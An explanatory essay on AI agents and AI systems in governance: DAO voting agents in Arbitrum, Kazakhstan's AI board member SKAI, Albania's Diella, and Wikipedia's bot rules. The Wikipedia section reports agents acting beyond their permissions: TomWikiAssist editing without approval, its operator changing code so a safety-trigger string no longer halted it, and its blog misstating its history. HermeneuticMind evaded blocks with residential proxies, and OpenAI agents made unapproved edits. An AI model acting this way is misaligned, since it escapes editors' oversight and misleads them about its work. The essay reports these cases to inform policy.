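Arbitrum, the DAO behind a network built on Ethereum, has already had to decide how much voting power to give AI agents. In September 2024 it lent 7 million of its tokens for a year to a voting pool run by the company Event Horizon, to give members with few tokens a say. Only about 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal, against a target of 2,625 participants, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*. Event Horizon then switched to AI agents, which cast 80 to 90 votes per proposal.

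The DAO had not approved this change. In May 2025 the research group L2BEAT asked members to choose between keeping the loan, cutting it to 100,000 tokens and ending it. By then the pool was the 19th-largest delegate. L2BEAT preferred the cut. In the discussion of its *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, it argued that the experiment could continue with a pool too small to sway votes or attract people who wanted to capture it. One delegate objected that the tokens were for "voter enfranchisement, not AI experimentation", and another voted to end the programme. Event Horizon itself supported the review. *Lessons Learned* reports that the loan expired around September 2025 and that the DAO did not renew it.

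Other DAOs could combine several limits. The table applies them to the example above, in which the true result is 2,100 to 1,400. It assumes that one in ten principals responds to a request for confirmation, that half renew an agent's authority when it expires, and that tokens and opinions are spread evenly among principals.

| Remedy | Agents' share of votes cast | Could an error shared by the agents reverse the result? |
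| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57% | Yes, if it changes 351 votes |
| Advice only | 0% | Only by misleading people; 151 changed votes would be enough |
| Required confirmation | 12% | No, the agents have too few votes |
| Limits by subject | 57% on permitted subjects, 0% on others | Only on permitted subjects |
| Expiry of authority | 40% | Yes, if it changes 251 votes |
| Public labels | 57% | Yes, but members could see the split |

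Advice alone does not remove the risk, because people who follow the same bad advice make the same mistake. Confirmation gives the best protection in this example, and it also answers the objection that a prediction is not consent. However, it reduces turnout from 35% of tokens to 17%, so a DAO that requires a minimum turnout might be unable to decide anything. Principals may also confirm without reading, in which case confirmation gives little protection.

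Limiting agents to certain subjects is a reasonable compromise if they handle routine adjustments and people keep decisions about the treasury and the voting rules. But someone has to classify the proposals, and an author could hide an important change in one that looks routine. DAO-AI's results suggest another difficulty, because its agent did well on lopsided votes, where an extra vote hardly matters, and poorly on close ones, which a DAO can't always identify in advance.

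Expiry makes members reconsider the arrangement, though it does not prevent a bad vote. It also gave the Arbitrum DAO a simple way to hold the operator to account, because the DAO could take back the voting power by letting the arrangement expire.

Labels don't change the count either, but they would have helped Arbitrum distinguish a rise in participation from a rise in AI votes. In the example, they would show that people favoured the proposal by 900–600 while the misled agents opposed it by 1,200–800. If the agents' votes would reverse the result among people who voted directly, a DAO could pause before closing the poll and ask the agents' principals to confirm those votes. This would sometimes delay a legitimate result, because holders who rely on agents may disagree with those who vote directly, but it would ask for their attention only when their agents were about to change the outcome.

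## Seats and offices given to AI: Kazakhstan's SKAI and Albania's Diella

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who then make many of its most important decisions. Unlike an AI representative that votes shares, an AI director votes on those board decisions, in a seat that carries legal duties when a person holds it. In autumn 2025 Kazakhstan's government put an AI system on the board of the national wealth fund, and Albania's prime minister gave another AI system the title of minister.

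The Kazakh fund, Samruk-Kazyna, owns large stakes in the country's oil, mining, railway, telecoms and energy companies. The government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister chairs its board.

### SKAI's first meetings

At a technology forum in Astana in early October 2025, the fund presented SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, to Kazakhstan's president. In Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), the fund called it a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights. These cover strategic and financial decisions, according to Marabai (2025), in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

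SKAI uses a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM, and runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. The fund gave it the board's decisions since 2008, together with regulations and other documents. SKAI doesn't use the open internet, which helps keep board papers confidential but means that someone must choose which outside information it receives.

SKAI took part in its first meeting in mid-October, when the board reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. Its published contribution was a set of figures showing that purchases from Kazakh producers had risen by 75%, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) also reports 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier.

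The earlier number looks wrong because it implies fewer contracts than producers. A missing digit would explain it. The government's own account, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025), repeats the number. A reader can't tell whether the mistake came from SKAI, its data or whoever wrote the press release.

In January 2026 the fund's managing director for digitalisation told a government briefing that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings, each with three to seven agenda items. SKAI produced an opinion on each item and voted on that basis. Like the other directors, it voted "for" on practically all of them, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*.

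The fund's annual report confirms the number of meetings. The attendance table in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* lists SKAI as attending six of the seven meetings held after it joined. The only explanation for the missed meeting is a general note that absent members had "objective reasons".

### Why agreement is weak evidence

A program that always voted yes would have had almost the same record as SKAI, but that doesn't mean SKAI's votes were wrong. Managers and committees usually remove the obvious problems from a proposal before it reaches the board, so a careful director will also approve most proposals.

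SKAI could also have learned from past decisions what this board tends to approve, and could then predict a vote quite well without assessing the proposal. The agent that Capponi and colleagues tested on DAO votes had a similar problem. It matched most of the results, but most of them were lopsided.

Six meetings are also too few to distinguish a careful director from one who approves everything. The board considered about four items per meeting in 2025, and at that rate SKAI would have cast roughly 24 votes. If one proposal in twenty has a flaw serious enough to oppose, a careful director would still have about a 29% chance (0.95²⁴) of voting yes on all 24.

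The few items on which SKAI did not vote "for" would be more informative, especially alongside its reasons and the board's response, but BAQ.KZ's report does not identify them. The fund could also save SKAI's opinion before the directors discuss an item, then check whether it included any points they missed. It could test SKAI on old proposals that turned out badly, as long as SKAI had no information from after the original vote. A simpler test would be to put a deliberate error in a practice paper, such as counting the same pipeline's revenue twice, and check whether SKAI's opinion mentioned it.

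Votes also leave out much of what a good director does. She may persuade managers to lower a debt limit before the board votes, then vote with everyone else to approve the revised plan. SKAI's opinions may have improved some proposals in this way, but the voting record can't show whether they did.

### The natural-person rule

Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies or other legal entities, to be board members. The Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders (QAMS) asked the fund how SKAI could hold a seat under this rule.

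The fund relied on a separate law that governs Samruk-Kazyna. Article 8(1) of that law states that the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. In *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, Ospanov (2025), a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, finds this unconvincing because Article 8(1) settles who elects the directors but not who is eligible. Under the same law, ordinary company law applies to the fund unless the law sets a different rule, and it sets none on eligibility.

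Ospanov adds that the fund's reading is too broad. If the shareholder's power to elect directors overrode the natural-person rule, the government could presumably elect a company to the board too, which Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not allow.

QAMS also asked the country's financial regulator, which sided against the fund. In its reply, as QAMS published it, the regulator said the natural-person rule is mandatory for every joint-stock company, regardless of its ownership or any state stake. It added that the fund's governance code has no provisions on AI, and that an independent director needs professional judgment and personal and fiduciary responsibility. The Russian news agency TASS reported the reply in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, and said QAMS had also asked the Prosecutor General's Office for a legal assessment.

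A court could disagree with the regulator's letter. But Article 54(1) is clearly worded, and the fund did not explain in its reply how SKAI could meet the article's requirements.

### What an invalid seat would change

If SKAI's seat is invalid, the board's decisions are not automatically invalid, but Ospanov is concerned that SKAI's participation may break the procedures for making them. Article 54(1) also forbids directors to delegate their functions. Because SKAI cannot sign a ballot, a person has to upload its papers, set up its participation and perhaps sign for it, which a court might see as delegation.

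The fund's board held five of its 21 meetings in 2025 in person and the other 16 by absentee ballot. SKAI took part in six meetings, so at least one of them must have been held by absentee ballot. Someone had to turn SKAI's output into a ballot, or the fund had to record SKAI's vote in some other way.

SKAI's seat can also affect the count in board votes. The board, which had seven human members and SKAI in December 2025, decides by simple majority. For illustration, the table assumes that at least half the members must take part and that the chairman has no casting vote.

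| Situation | If SKAI's seat is valid | If it is invalid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone votes yes | Passes 8–0 | Passes 7–0 |
| People vote 4–3 in favour, SKAI votes no | Fails on a 4–4 tie | Passes 4–3 |
| Only three people and SKAI take part, and all vote yes | Passes, with four of eight members present | Fails, with three of seven members present |

The votes in 2025 seem to have been close to the first case. Five of the human directors attended all 21 meetings, so even on an eight-member board, more than half the members took part, not counting SKAI. If the human directors also agreed on nearly everything, SKAI's vote probably changed no result that year.

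Few people could bring a challenge, either. Under Article 58, a director can challenge a decision in court if it broke the required procedure and she was absent or voted against it. A shareholder can challenge an unlawful decision that harms the company's interests or the shareholder's own. Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder is the government, which appointed SKAI. Small shareholders in the fund's subsidiaries own no shares in the fund itself, which may be why QAMS turned to the regulator and the prosecutors.

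Still, the board sets the terms of large bond issues and approves purchases of major stakes in other companies, and a lender or business partner may not want to rely on the courts being lenient. Ospanov recommends that investors ask for written assurances of compensation in case a court cancels a decision because SKAI took part. They might also ask the fund and the authorities to confirm that such decisions are lawful.

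The fund gains very little by taking this risk. If SKAI gave its opinions without voting, the directors would have the same analysis and nobody would have a reason to dispute the vote count. Ospanov describes such an arrangement at International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi, which created a position of AI observer for a system called Aiden Insight. The system follows the board's discussions and offers analysis and recommendations, but is not a director.

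### Member, independent director or pilot

Official documents differ on what kind of member SKAI is. On 25 September 2025, the government removed one of the fund's human directors. The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange then reported a six-person board in *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025). The total excluded SKAI, which joined on 26 September.

One more person joined in December, bringing the number of human directors to seven. But the exchange's next notice, *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund* (KASE, 2025), gave the total as "eight people", so it must have included SKAI. That director left in March 2026 and a successor joined in April. *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (KASE, 2026) again gave the total as eight.

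SKAI does not count as one of the independent directors, although the fund introduced it as an independent member and, according to Ospanov, notified the exchange that it was an independent director. In its December release, Samruk-Kazyna (2025) counted eight members, four of them independent. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, in the fund's 2025 sustainability report, lists four people as the independent directors and SKAI only as a member.

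Four of the board's eight directors (50%) are independent. Counting SKAI as independent would raise the share to 62.5%, slightly above the "up to 60%" that the fund's governance code recommends.

There are also good reasons to doubt that SKAI is independent. The government owns the fund, and a government ministry owns the language model behind SKAI. The computer SKAI runs on belongs to Kazakhtelecom, whose affairs may come before the board. Under the fund's rules, directors must declare conflicts of interest and may not vote where they have one. A human director who worked for Kazakhtelecom would probably have to step aside when the board discussed that company. It is not obvious how the rule applies to SKAI.

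Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* also uses the name SKAI for a planned assistant that would combine AI assistants for finance, investment, procurement and other work. If managers prepare a proposal with the same model and data that the board's AI member uses to assess it, the AI member may well repeat any mistakes they make. Human directors are supposed to supervise management, so the fund would need to keep the two uses separate.

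Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* also describes SKAI as less than a director, calling it a platform "used in the work of the Board of Directors". The same page sets a target for up to 70% of decisions in the wider group to be taken with AI support within two years. Such support would be easier to reconcile with the company law than a board seat, since it does not require a vote.

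In June 2026, Kazakhstan's national railway company, which Samruk-Kazyna owns, described the seat more cautiously, calling SKAI an "additional member on a pilot basis". The description appears under *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* in the company's draft document for listing its shares in Hong Kong. In August, Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* web page still listed SKAI as a member but did not call it independent.

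In November, *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reported, based on the railway's June filing, that SKAI remained on the board as a pilot. SKAI therefore appears to have kept its seat well after the regulator's letter, but the filing is not direct evidence that it was still voting in November.

In December the government appointed a new chief executive of the fund, after anti-corruption officers detained his predecessor on 11 November, according to Kazpravda.kz's *Назначен председатель правления «Самрук-Қазына»* (2026). The president also gave the government a month to draft a reform of the fund, according to Ак Жайык's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*. Neither report connects SKAI with the detention. The reform could change the board, but Ак Жайык's report does not mention SKAI's seat.

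### Albania's Diella

Albania gave an AI system a grander title but left legal responsibility with a person. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as the minister for public procurement in his new government. Diella was already the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services, where it helped people obtain official documents. Albania's National Agency for Information Society had developed Diella with Microsoft.

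The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister", so Albanians who object to what Diella does know which politician to blame. Responsibility is less clear in Kazakhstan, where the government elected SKAI as a board member in its own right. Diella still cannot legally be a minister, because Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for election to parliament, which rules out software. The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional and said it would go to the Constitutional Court.

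Rama planned to move decisions on public tenders from the ministries to Diella step by step, and promised that this would make the tenders free of corruption. The government did not explain at the time what human oversight there would be. These plans and promises don't show how many tenders Diella has decided since or whether the constitutional challenge succeeded.

Suppose a construction firm loses a tender for a school because the system misread its safety certificate. If a ministry official checks the ranking and signs the award, the firm can ask that official for reasons and appeal the decision. If the ranking takes effect automatically, the firm has to find out who can correct it. Knowing that the prime minister is responsible for Diella may help voters at the next election, but it won't get the firm's certificate reread before construction starts.

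Automated scoring would also leave some opportunities for corruption. An official could write a tender that only one company can satisfy, for example by requiring experience with an obscure building method. The AI could then score every bid correctly and still choose the company the official wanted. To prevent this, Diella or an independent person would have to check the requirements before bidding opened.

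### Zhaoyi Li's artificial fiduciaries

Kazakhstan appointed an AI director without changing the law that excludes AI from the role. In *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024), the legal scholar Zhaoyi Li argues that AI systems could serve as independent directors of American companies, but proposes changing the law first. Directors owe their company a fiduciary duty, much as fund managers do to their clients. Heminway (2026) reviews the article in *Bots as Corporate Directors?* and remains sceptical of the proposal.

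Li wants to address familiar weaknesses of human boards. Directors may put their own interests before the company's, or be too friendly with its managers to challenge them, and some boards are much better than others. The prospect of a better-paid job from the chief executive would not influence an AI director, though its developers might have interests of their own.

The artificial fiduciaries would be a minority on the board and work within defined procedures. A company could train one on past decisions. Li places its role between "a human fiduciary and a tool". She builds on Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson's suggestion that companies could hire specialist firms to provide the services of a board.

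Legislators would first have to remove the requirement that directors be natural persons. Li also proposes that they require a certain number of human directors and set an artificial fiduciary's term limits, contract renewal rules and voting rights. Shareholders would get a statutory right to sue it.

She then adapts the two main duties of a director. The *duty of care* requires directors to inform themselves and to take reasonable care over decisions. For an AI system, the people who select its data and test it have to take much of this care before the meeting. If an artificial director supported buying a shipping company on the basis of freight prices from before a crash, a court could ask who had supplied the prices and whether the board had checked that they were current. Li would also judge the output against established standards, so a sufficiently poor recommendation could breach the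 duty.

The *duty of loyalty* requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own. Li therefore wants the programmers and those who hire them to be impartial, and the data to come from varied sources. The system would also have to keep the company's information confidential. If the shipping company's owner had paid for the AI's development, the AI might favour the purchase despite having no interest of its own, and the people who built or chose it would be the disloyal ones.

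Li acknowledges that the system may inherit bias from its data or only appear objective. Its recommendations may be impossible to explain, and human directors may give them too much weight. It may also lack moral judgment and a long-term vision for the company. Li proposes technical safeguards and board procedures in response. Heminway credits Li's work but finds too many questions still open, and would not suggest an AI director to the boards she sits on or advises.

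Legislators may act before these questions are answered. Heminway reports that Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has announced plans to legislate for an "Artificial Intelligence Company", with AI instead of people as its directors. This goes well beyond Li's proposal, which keeps AI directors in the minority.

### Can anyone sanction an AI director?

Joanne McEnteggart, an executive at the fund-services firm IQ-EQ, raised the main objection when she told Birchall that a bot "cannot be held personally responsible in law" and that nobody can vouch that it is fit to sit on a board. The Kazakh regulator makes much the same point in its description of an independent director.

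Li's right to sue would only partly meet this objection. Suppose the shipping purchase costs the company $10 million and a court finds that the artificial fiduciary breached its duty of care. The software has no money, and if the company has to pay on its behalf, the shareholders are compensating themselves. Someone else has to pay the damages, such as the developer, an insurer or the firm that supplies the AI.

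Holding directors liable provides compensation, but it also encourages them to be careful. A director who may lose her savings, her reputation or the right to serve has a reason to read the papers before she votes. A court order against a program gives it no such reason. The company can remove or retrain the program, which may prevent the same error, but the incentive to be careful has to apply to people who can respond to it.

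Even so, not every director has to be human. Ospanov notes that some legal systems allow companies to be directors, including that of the Astana International Financial Centre, a zone within Kazakhstan that has its own company rules. Like an AI system, a company can't be imprisoned, but it can own assets, buy insurance and lose customers. An AI firm could occupy a seat on similar terms and accept liability for whatever its system does.

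That version of Li's proposal seems the most workable, because shareholders would know whom to sue and the firm would have money at stake. But the real director would then be the firm, using AI to do the work, and much of the case for treating the AI itself as a fiduciary would disappear. Kazakhstan has not set up anything like this for SKAI. The government can end SKAI's appointment early, as it can for any director of the fund, but SKAI would lose nothing if it did.

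### Directors who rely on AI

An AI's vote or advice does not release the human directors from their duties. Samruk-Kazyna's annual report applies this principle to the board's committees, stating that their existence does not exempt board members from responsibility for the board's decisions. It would be strange to treat SKAI differently, since committee members are at least people whom the directors can question and who share the responsibility.

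In the United States, Delaware's corporation statute protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also covers reliance on outside experts if the director reasonably believes the matter is within their competence and the company chose them with reasonable care. The statute refers to an expert as a "person", so it does not clearly cover an AI system acting alone. A director would be safer relying on a named employee who had checked the AI's analysis and presented it as her own.

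Under the *business judgment rule*, courts also tend not to second-guess directors who made an informed decision in good faith and without a conflict of interest. One objection Li considers is that a court might extend the same deference to an AI's output when the AI effectively decided the matter. If the human directors had simply accepted that output, the court would be protecting a judgment that no person had made.

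Directors can avoid this without repeating all of the AI's work. They can ask which documents it used, compare a few important numbers with the originals and record why they accepted its advice. At SKAI's first meeting, for example, a director with the published figures could have asked how 516 producers had signed only 414 contracts.

This has limits. Directors who receive hundreds of pages of AI analysis the night before a vote are close to being in Elish's moral crumple zone. But the board controls its own timetable, so it can delay the decision, and it can also refuse to use a system it can't supervise.

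### What boards were doing by November 2026

Most boards had not gone as far as Kazakhstan. McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that boards mostly used AI to summarise papers and tidy up minutes. Lloyds Banking Group had become the first company in Britain's FTSE 100 index to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Its directors and executives reportedly used the agent to plan agendas and analyse material before meetings.

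Some directors used AI to argue with them. One chief executive had it play an activist investor, and a director at another company asked it to make the case against every proposed acquisition. Other executives rehearsed difficult meetings with digital replicas of their colleagues. These uses are easier to defend than giving AI a vote, because a bad argument does little harm if the directors can recognise it. They may also spare a director the awkwardness of opposing a colleague's favourite deal, although directors could start leaving all the criticism to the AI.

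Boards were also starting to discuss limits on AI. In a survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors reported that their board was reviewing which decisions to reserve for people. Board Intelligence, which ran the survey, sells AI software to boards, so its respondents may be more interested in the subject than most. Its chief executive, Pippa Begg, expects AI to interrupt meetings one day to point out mistakes, but she called giving it a formal legal vote "a dangerous leap". Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors at the search firm Odgers, knew of boards that had given a bot a seat and a vote, but called this "very uncommon".

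An AI without a vote can still determine the outcome of a close one. McEnteggart reported that some boards had used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. If eight directors are split 4–4 and one changes her vote because of the AI's recommendation, the minutes will show a 5–3 decision by people. She remains legally responsible for her vote, so she needs to be able to defend it without pointing to the AI.

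## Wikipedia: registered bots and unannounced AI agents

Samruk-Kazyna's directors knew that SKAI was software, but editors of the English Wikipedia often can't tell whether another editor is a person or a program, because almost anyone can edit and many people use pseudonyms. Wikipedia has allowed automated editors, called bots, since 2002. They do repetitive work such as undoing vandalism and archiving old discussions. Volunteers wrote the rules for bots long before language models could hold a conversation.

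### One request for approval

The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy requires approval for each task a bot performs. For example, an experienced editor who wants a bot to archive old threads on the discussion page of a volunteer project about railways would need approval for that task.

Priya first asks the project's members whether they want this, because her request has to show consensus for the task. She then creates a separate account, RailwayArchiveBot. Its user page describes the task, states how often and how fast the bot runs, and identifies Priya's own account as the operator's. She doesn't have to give her legal name.

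Priya explains in her request that the bot will run every night and move any thread that has had no reply for 30 days. Any editor can comment, as can the Bot Approvals Group, volunteers with experience of bots whom the community has approved for this role. Someone asks what will happen to threads that are waiting for an administrator, so Priya adds an exception for them.

A member of the group then approves a short trial, perhaps of 50 edits. The bot has to work slowly enough for people to review what it does, and Priya must check its edits and repair any mistakes. If it archives an active thread because the latest comment has no date, she restores the thread and corrects the code, and the group extends the trial. Once the bot works properly, the group approves the task, and a bureaucrat (a volunteer who manages user permissions) adds a "bot" flag to the account.

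The flag identifies the account as a bot but also hides its edits from the default list of recent changes. Fewer people see those edits, so the checks before approval matter more. By convention, a bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit permission, or 28,800 a day if it runs nonstop.

Priya can later change the 30 days to 21 without asking again, but she needs another request to archive a different project's page. If someone complains, she has to answer herself, because operators should not use a bot account to reply to messages about the bot. She is also responsible for repairing any damage. Any administrator can block the bot if it does something outside its approved task, and editors can ask the group to withdraw its approval.

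### What bots may not decide

An approved bot may carry out decisions that people have already made. People still decide whether the task is worth doing, whether the trial was good enough and whether to block the bot. They also settle disputes about what an article should contain by discussing them until they reach a consensus. This differs from Community Notes, where an AI may propose a note but only people rate it.

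The policy also bars bots from many tasks that require judgment. A bot generally may not correct spelling without supervision, since it might change a quotation that contains a misspelling. The community can allow exceptions if it accepts the error rate, as it has for bots that undo vandalism. Some bots have administrators' powers, but only if their operators are already administrators.

These rules work best when an operator can say in advance what the program will do. Priya can describe her archiving bot in a sentence. An AI agent that chooses its own articles, writes the text and answers objections is much closer to the machines Matthias worried about, whose operators can't predict what they will do. Its operator could still accept responsibility, but neither the operator nor the approvals group could learn much from 50 trial edits about how it would handle an unfamiliar subject.

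### From new articles to all article text

Wikipedia's restrictions on text from large language models (LLMs) became much broader between 2025 and 2026. In August 2025, editors adopted a rule allowing administrators to delete some apparently AI-generated articles without the usual discussion. By December, Wikipedia also had a guideline against using LLMs to generate new articles from scratch, but it did not cover pasting an AI-written paragraph into an existing article.

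By early 2026, another rule limited the use of LLMs in formal debates between editors, according to carwilb's *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*. Editors could close a new topic if nobody was willing to explain the idea in their own words, and reopen it once the person who started it had done so.

Meanwhile, administrators were receiving more and more reports about large language models (LLMs), according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. On 20 March 2026, editors accepted a stronger guideline on writing articles with LLMs, by a vote of 40 to 2 according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), or 44 to 2 according to other reports. The March version prohibits using LLMs to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions. Editors may use an LLM to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review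 the suggestions and the LLM adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from other Wikipedias, under separate guidance.

By October, the editing policy prohibited using AI to "create or rewrite articles, generate images or comment", with a few exceptions, according to Diff's *AI and the Future of Wikimedia* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, has been more favourable to AI. Its 2025 strategy proposed that AI help editors with routine work without replacing them.

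The March guideline regulates text, and the bot policy regulates automated accounts. An agent that only repaired broken links would need approval as a bot even if it generated no prose. A person who pastes in one AI-written paragraph breaks the guideline without operating a bot, while an agent that writes articles by itself breaks both rules.

In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales did not trust agents to edit articles directly, but he suggested that they could alert editors to obscure news. People could then check each report before changing the encyclopedia.

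### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began writing about AI safety and long-term forecasting. An AI agent ran the account, using Anthropic's Claude model and OpenClaw, software that lets a model act autonomously. IBTimes UK identifies the operator as Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent.

Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case. The agent replied that it was an AI and added a notice to its user page accepting "responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its work. Like SKAI, it had nothing to lose if it broke that promise. The bot policy made its operator responsible, but he had not asked for approval.

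One editor then posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. An administrator named Lebleu, who edits as Chaotic Enby, blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

Less than a week later, Lebleu asked on the account's talk page what the agent had been for. Blocked users can normally still edit their own talk pages, and the agent answered at length, giving the full name of its alleged operator. An editor posted the string again, but this time it didn't work. The agent's public code, when checked again, contained evidence that the operator had changed it between the two attempts.

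The agent next posted a complaint about the editor who had tried to stop it, alleging that using the string was harassment and that the editor had insulted it with the word "clanker". It couldn't submit a formal complaint while blocked, so it asked an uninvolved editor to submit one. Administrators then withdrew its access to the talk page as well.

The agent moved to a blog, where it accepted in *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026) that the block was "fair" but objected to being asked who ran it. Lebleu had asked whether Jacobs told the agent to edit Wikipedia or whether it had decided to do so itself. The post treats this as a question about the agent's autonomy, but the editors also needed to know whether anyone was supervising the account and could stop it from returning under another name.

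According to the agent's blog, as Gizmodo describes it, the operator told the agent to edit Wikipedia, but the agent chose the articles and made the changes without human approval. The blog is unreliable, though. The agent wrote that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone flagged it, but The Wikipedian's dates allow for only a few days. The agent also left its complaint out of *The Interrogation*. Jacobs called the ban an overreaction and said, in comments Gizmodo relays, that he might have suggested the agent write about it. The posts are therefore weak evidence that the agent decided on its own to protest.

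The articles themselves caused little trouble. The Wikipedian calls the one on Long Bets a "competent summary", though one that wouldn't satisfy an expert. The editors didn't have to prove the articles were bad, because operating a bot without approval was already grounds for a block. The policy compares approval to a driving licence, which even good drivers need.

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It made LLM-generated edits to many articles, ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary home internet connections. Editors blocked it, but this time there was no admission and no named operator.

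### Why it matters who is a machine

Wikipedia requires very little of new human editors before they start, because other people can check and undo their edits. Bots can edit faster than people can check, so Wikipedia requires much more of their operators. Editors therefore need to know which kind of account they are dealing with to apply the right rules.

Editing speed was once a useful clue that an account was automated, but an AI agent can edit as slowly as a person. In Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Lebleu, who proposed the March guideline, raised the concern that an agent could run 24 hours a day. Even at one edit every ten minutes, it would make 144 edits a day.

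Some of Wikipedia's rules don't depend on who or what is editing. Anyone can remove a claim that its source doesn't support, regardless of who wrote the claim. The bot policy treats disruptive high-speed editing the same way whether a person or a program does it. If only the articles mattered, better source checking might be enough.

Discussions are harder to protect. If an employee of a drug company runs six agents that all argue for leaving a lawsuit out of the company's article, one person's opinion looks like the opinion of six people. The other editors also spend time explaining the rules to accounts they assume belong to newcomers. A person may learn from this and become a useful editor, whereas an agent may just generate another long reply.

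The treatment of TomWikiAssist also gives other operators a reason to hide that their accounts are AI agents, since disclosing this leads to a ban. Lebleu made this point in comments to 404 Media, as reported by ForkLog. A workable approval route for useful agents would weaken this incentive. It could cover tasks such as checking whether links still work, but not writing articles, which the current rules don't allow.

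### Four ways to tell

Editors could rely on what an account declares, on its writing, on an identifier that connects an agent to its operator, or on a *personhood credential*, which shows that a real person holds the account but doesn't name them.

| Means | What it establishes | Main way it fails | Cost in privacy or access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-declaration | Someone using the account says it is AI | An operator leaves it out | Very little, unless it names the operator |
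| Text detection | The writing resembles AI text | It misses some AI text and flags some people | People may have to defend their own work |
| Agent identifier | An action came from a particular operator's registered agent | An unregistered agent uses an ordinary account | Operators must be traceable |
| Personhood credential | A person obtained the credential used for the account | The person lends it out or lets AI do the writing | People need an issuer that accepts them |

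**Self-declaration** is easy for an agent, but other editors also need to know whether its operator confirms what it says. TomWikiAssist volunteered its operator's full name, which Wikipedia's strict rule against revealing users' identities normally protects, and editors had no immediate way to confirm it. The bot policy handles this better. If RailwayArchiveBot's page links to Priya's account, and Priya confirms the link from that account, editors know whom to contact and she can remain pseudonymous.

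**Text detection** helped expose TomWikiAssist without its cooperation, but it is much less useful as proof. If a detector catches 90% of AI-written drafts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and 100 of 1,000 drafts come from AI, it flags 90 of those and 18 by people, so one flag in six is wrong. If only ten of the 1,000 drafts come from AI, the same detector flags nine of those and about 20 by people, so most of the flagged drafts are human.

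Under the March guideline, editors need more than stylistic evidence to impose sanctions, because some people write like LLMs. One problem Lebleu discusses in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) is unreliable citations. A reference to a nonexistent book is more useful evidence than an overused phrase, because editors can check it and it is a fault whoever wrote it. But even a perfect text detector couldn't tell an autonomous agent from a person who pasted in a chatbot's answer.

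**Agent identifiers** would suit operators who want their agents to be recognisable. An operator could register a cryptographic key with a website, and its agent would sign each request with a matching secret key. The site could check the signature, identify the operator, and limit or block all of that operator's agents at once. Wikipedia's registered bot accounts already work in a similar way, using a password and a user page instead of a signature.

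To explain why it wants better identification, the Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2026 that it had found edits it believed came from OpenAI's agents (Help Net Security, *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits*, 2026). Nearly all were tests on pages that ordinary readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently so that agents could use it to fetch data from other sites. The agents also made millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Nobody had sought approval for the bots. OpenAI told reporters that it was working with the foundation to analyse the activity (Khaleej Times, *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits*, 2026).

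The foundation had to investigate before it could attribute the traffic to OpenAI, and it called for AI systems that website owners can easily identify. Attribution would have been quicker if the agents had signed their requests. But agents that escape their operator's control, or whose operator wants to hide, could omit the signature. A site could refuse all unsigned automated traffic, but it would first have to recognise that traffic as automated. Requiring a signature from everyone would shut out people with ordinary browsers.

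**Personhood credentials** let people prove to websites that they are human. In the scheme that Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose, an issuer such as a government checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. When the holder joins a website, their device proves that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The site receives a code that stays the same if the holder tries to open a second account there. Other sites receive different codes, so sites can't use the codes to connect the holder's accounts.

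In the dispute over the drug company, this could stop one employee from presenting six agents as six people. But the limit applies separately to each issuer, so a site that accepts three issuers might let one person open three accounts. People may also sell or lend their credentials. People without the right documents may be unable to get a credential, and those who fear their government may not want to ask it for one, even if the technology protects their privacy.

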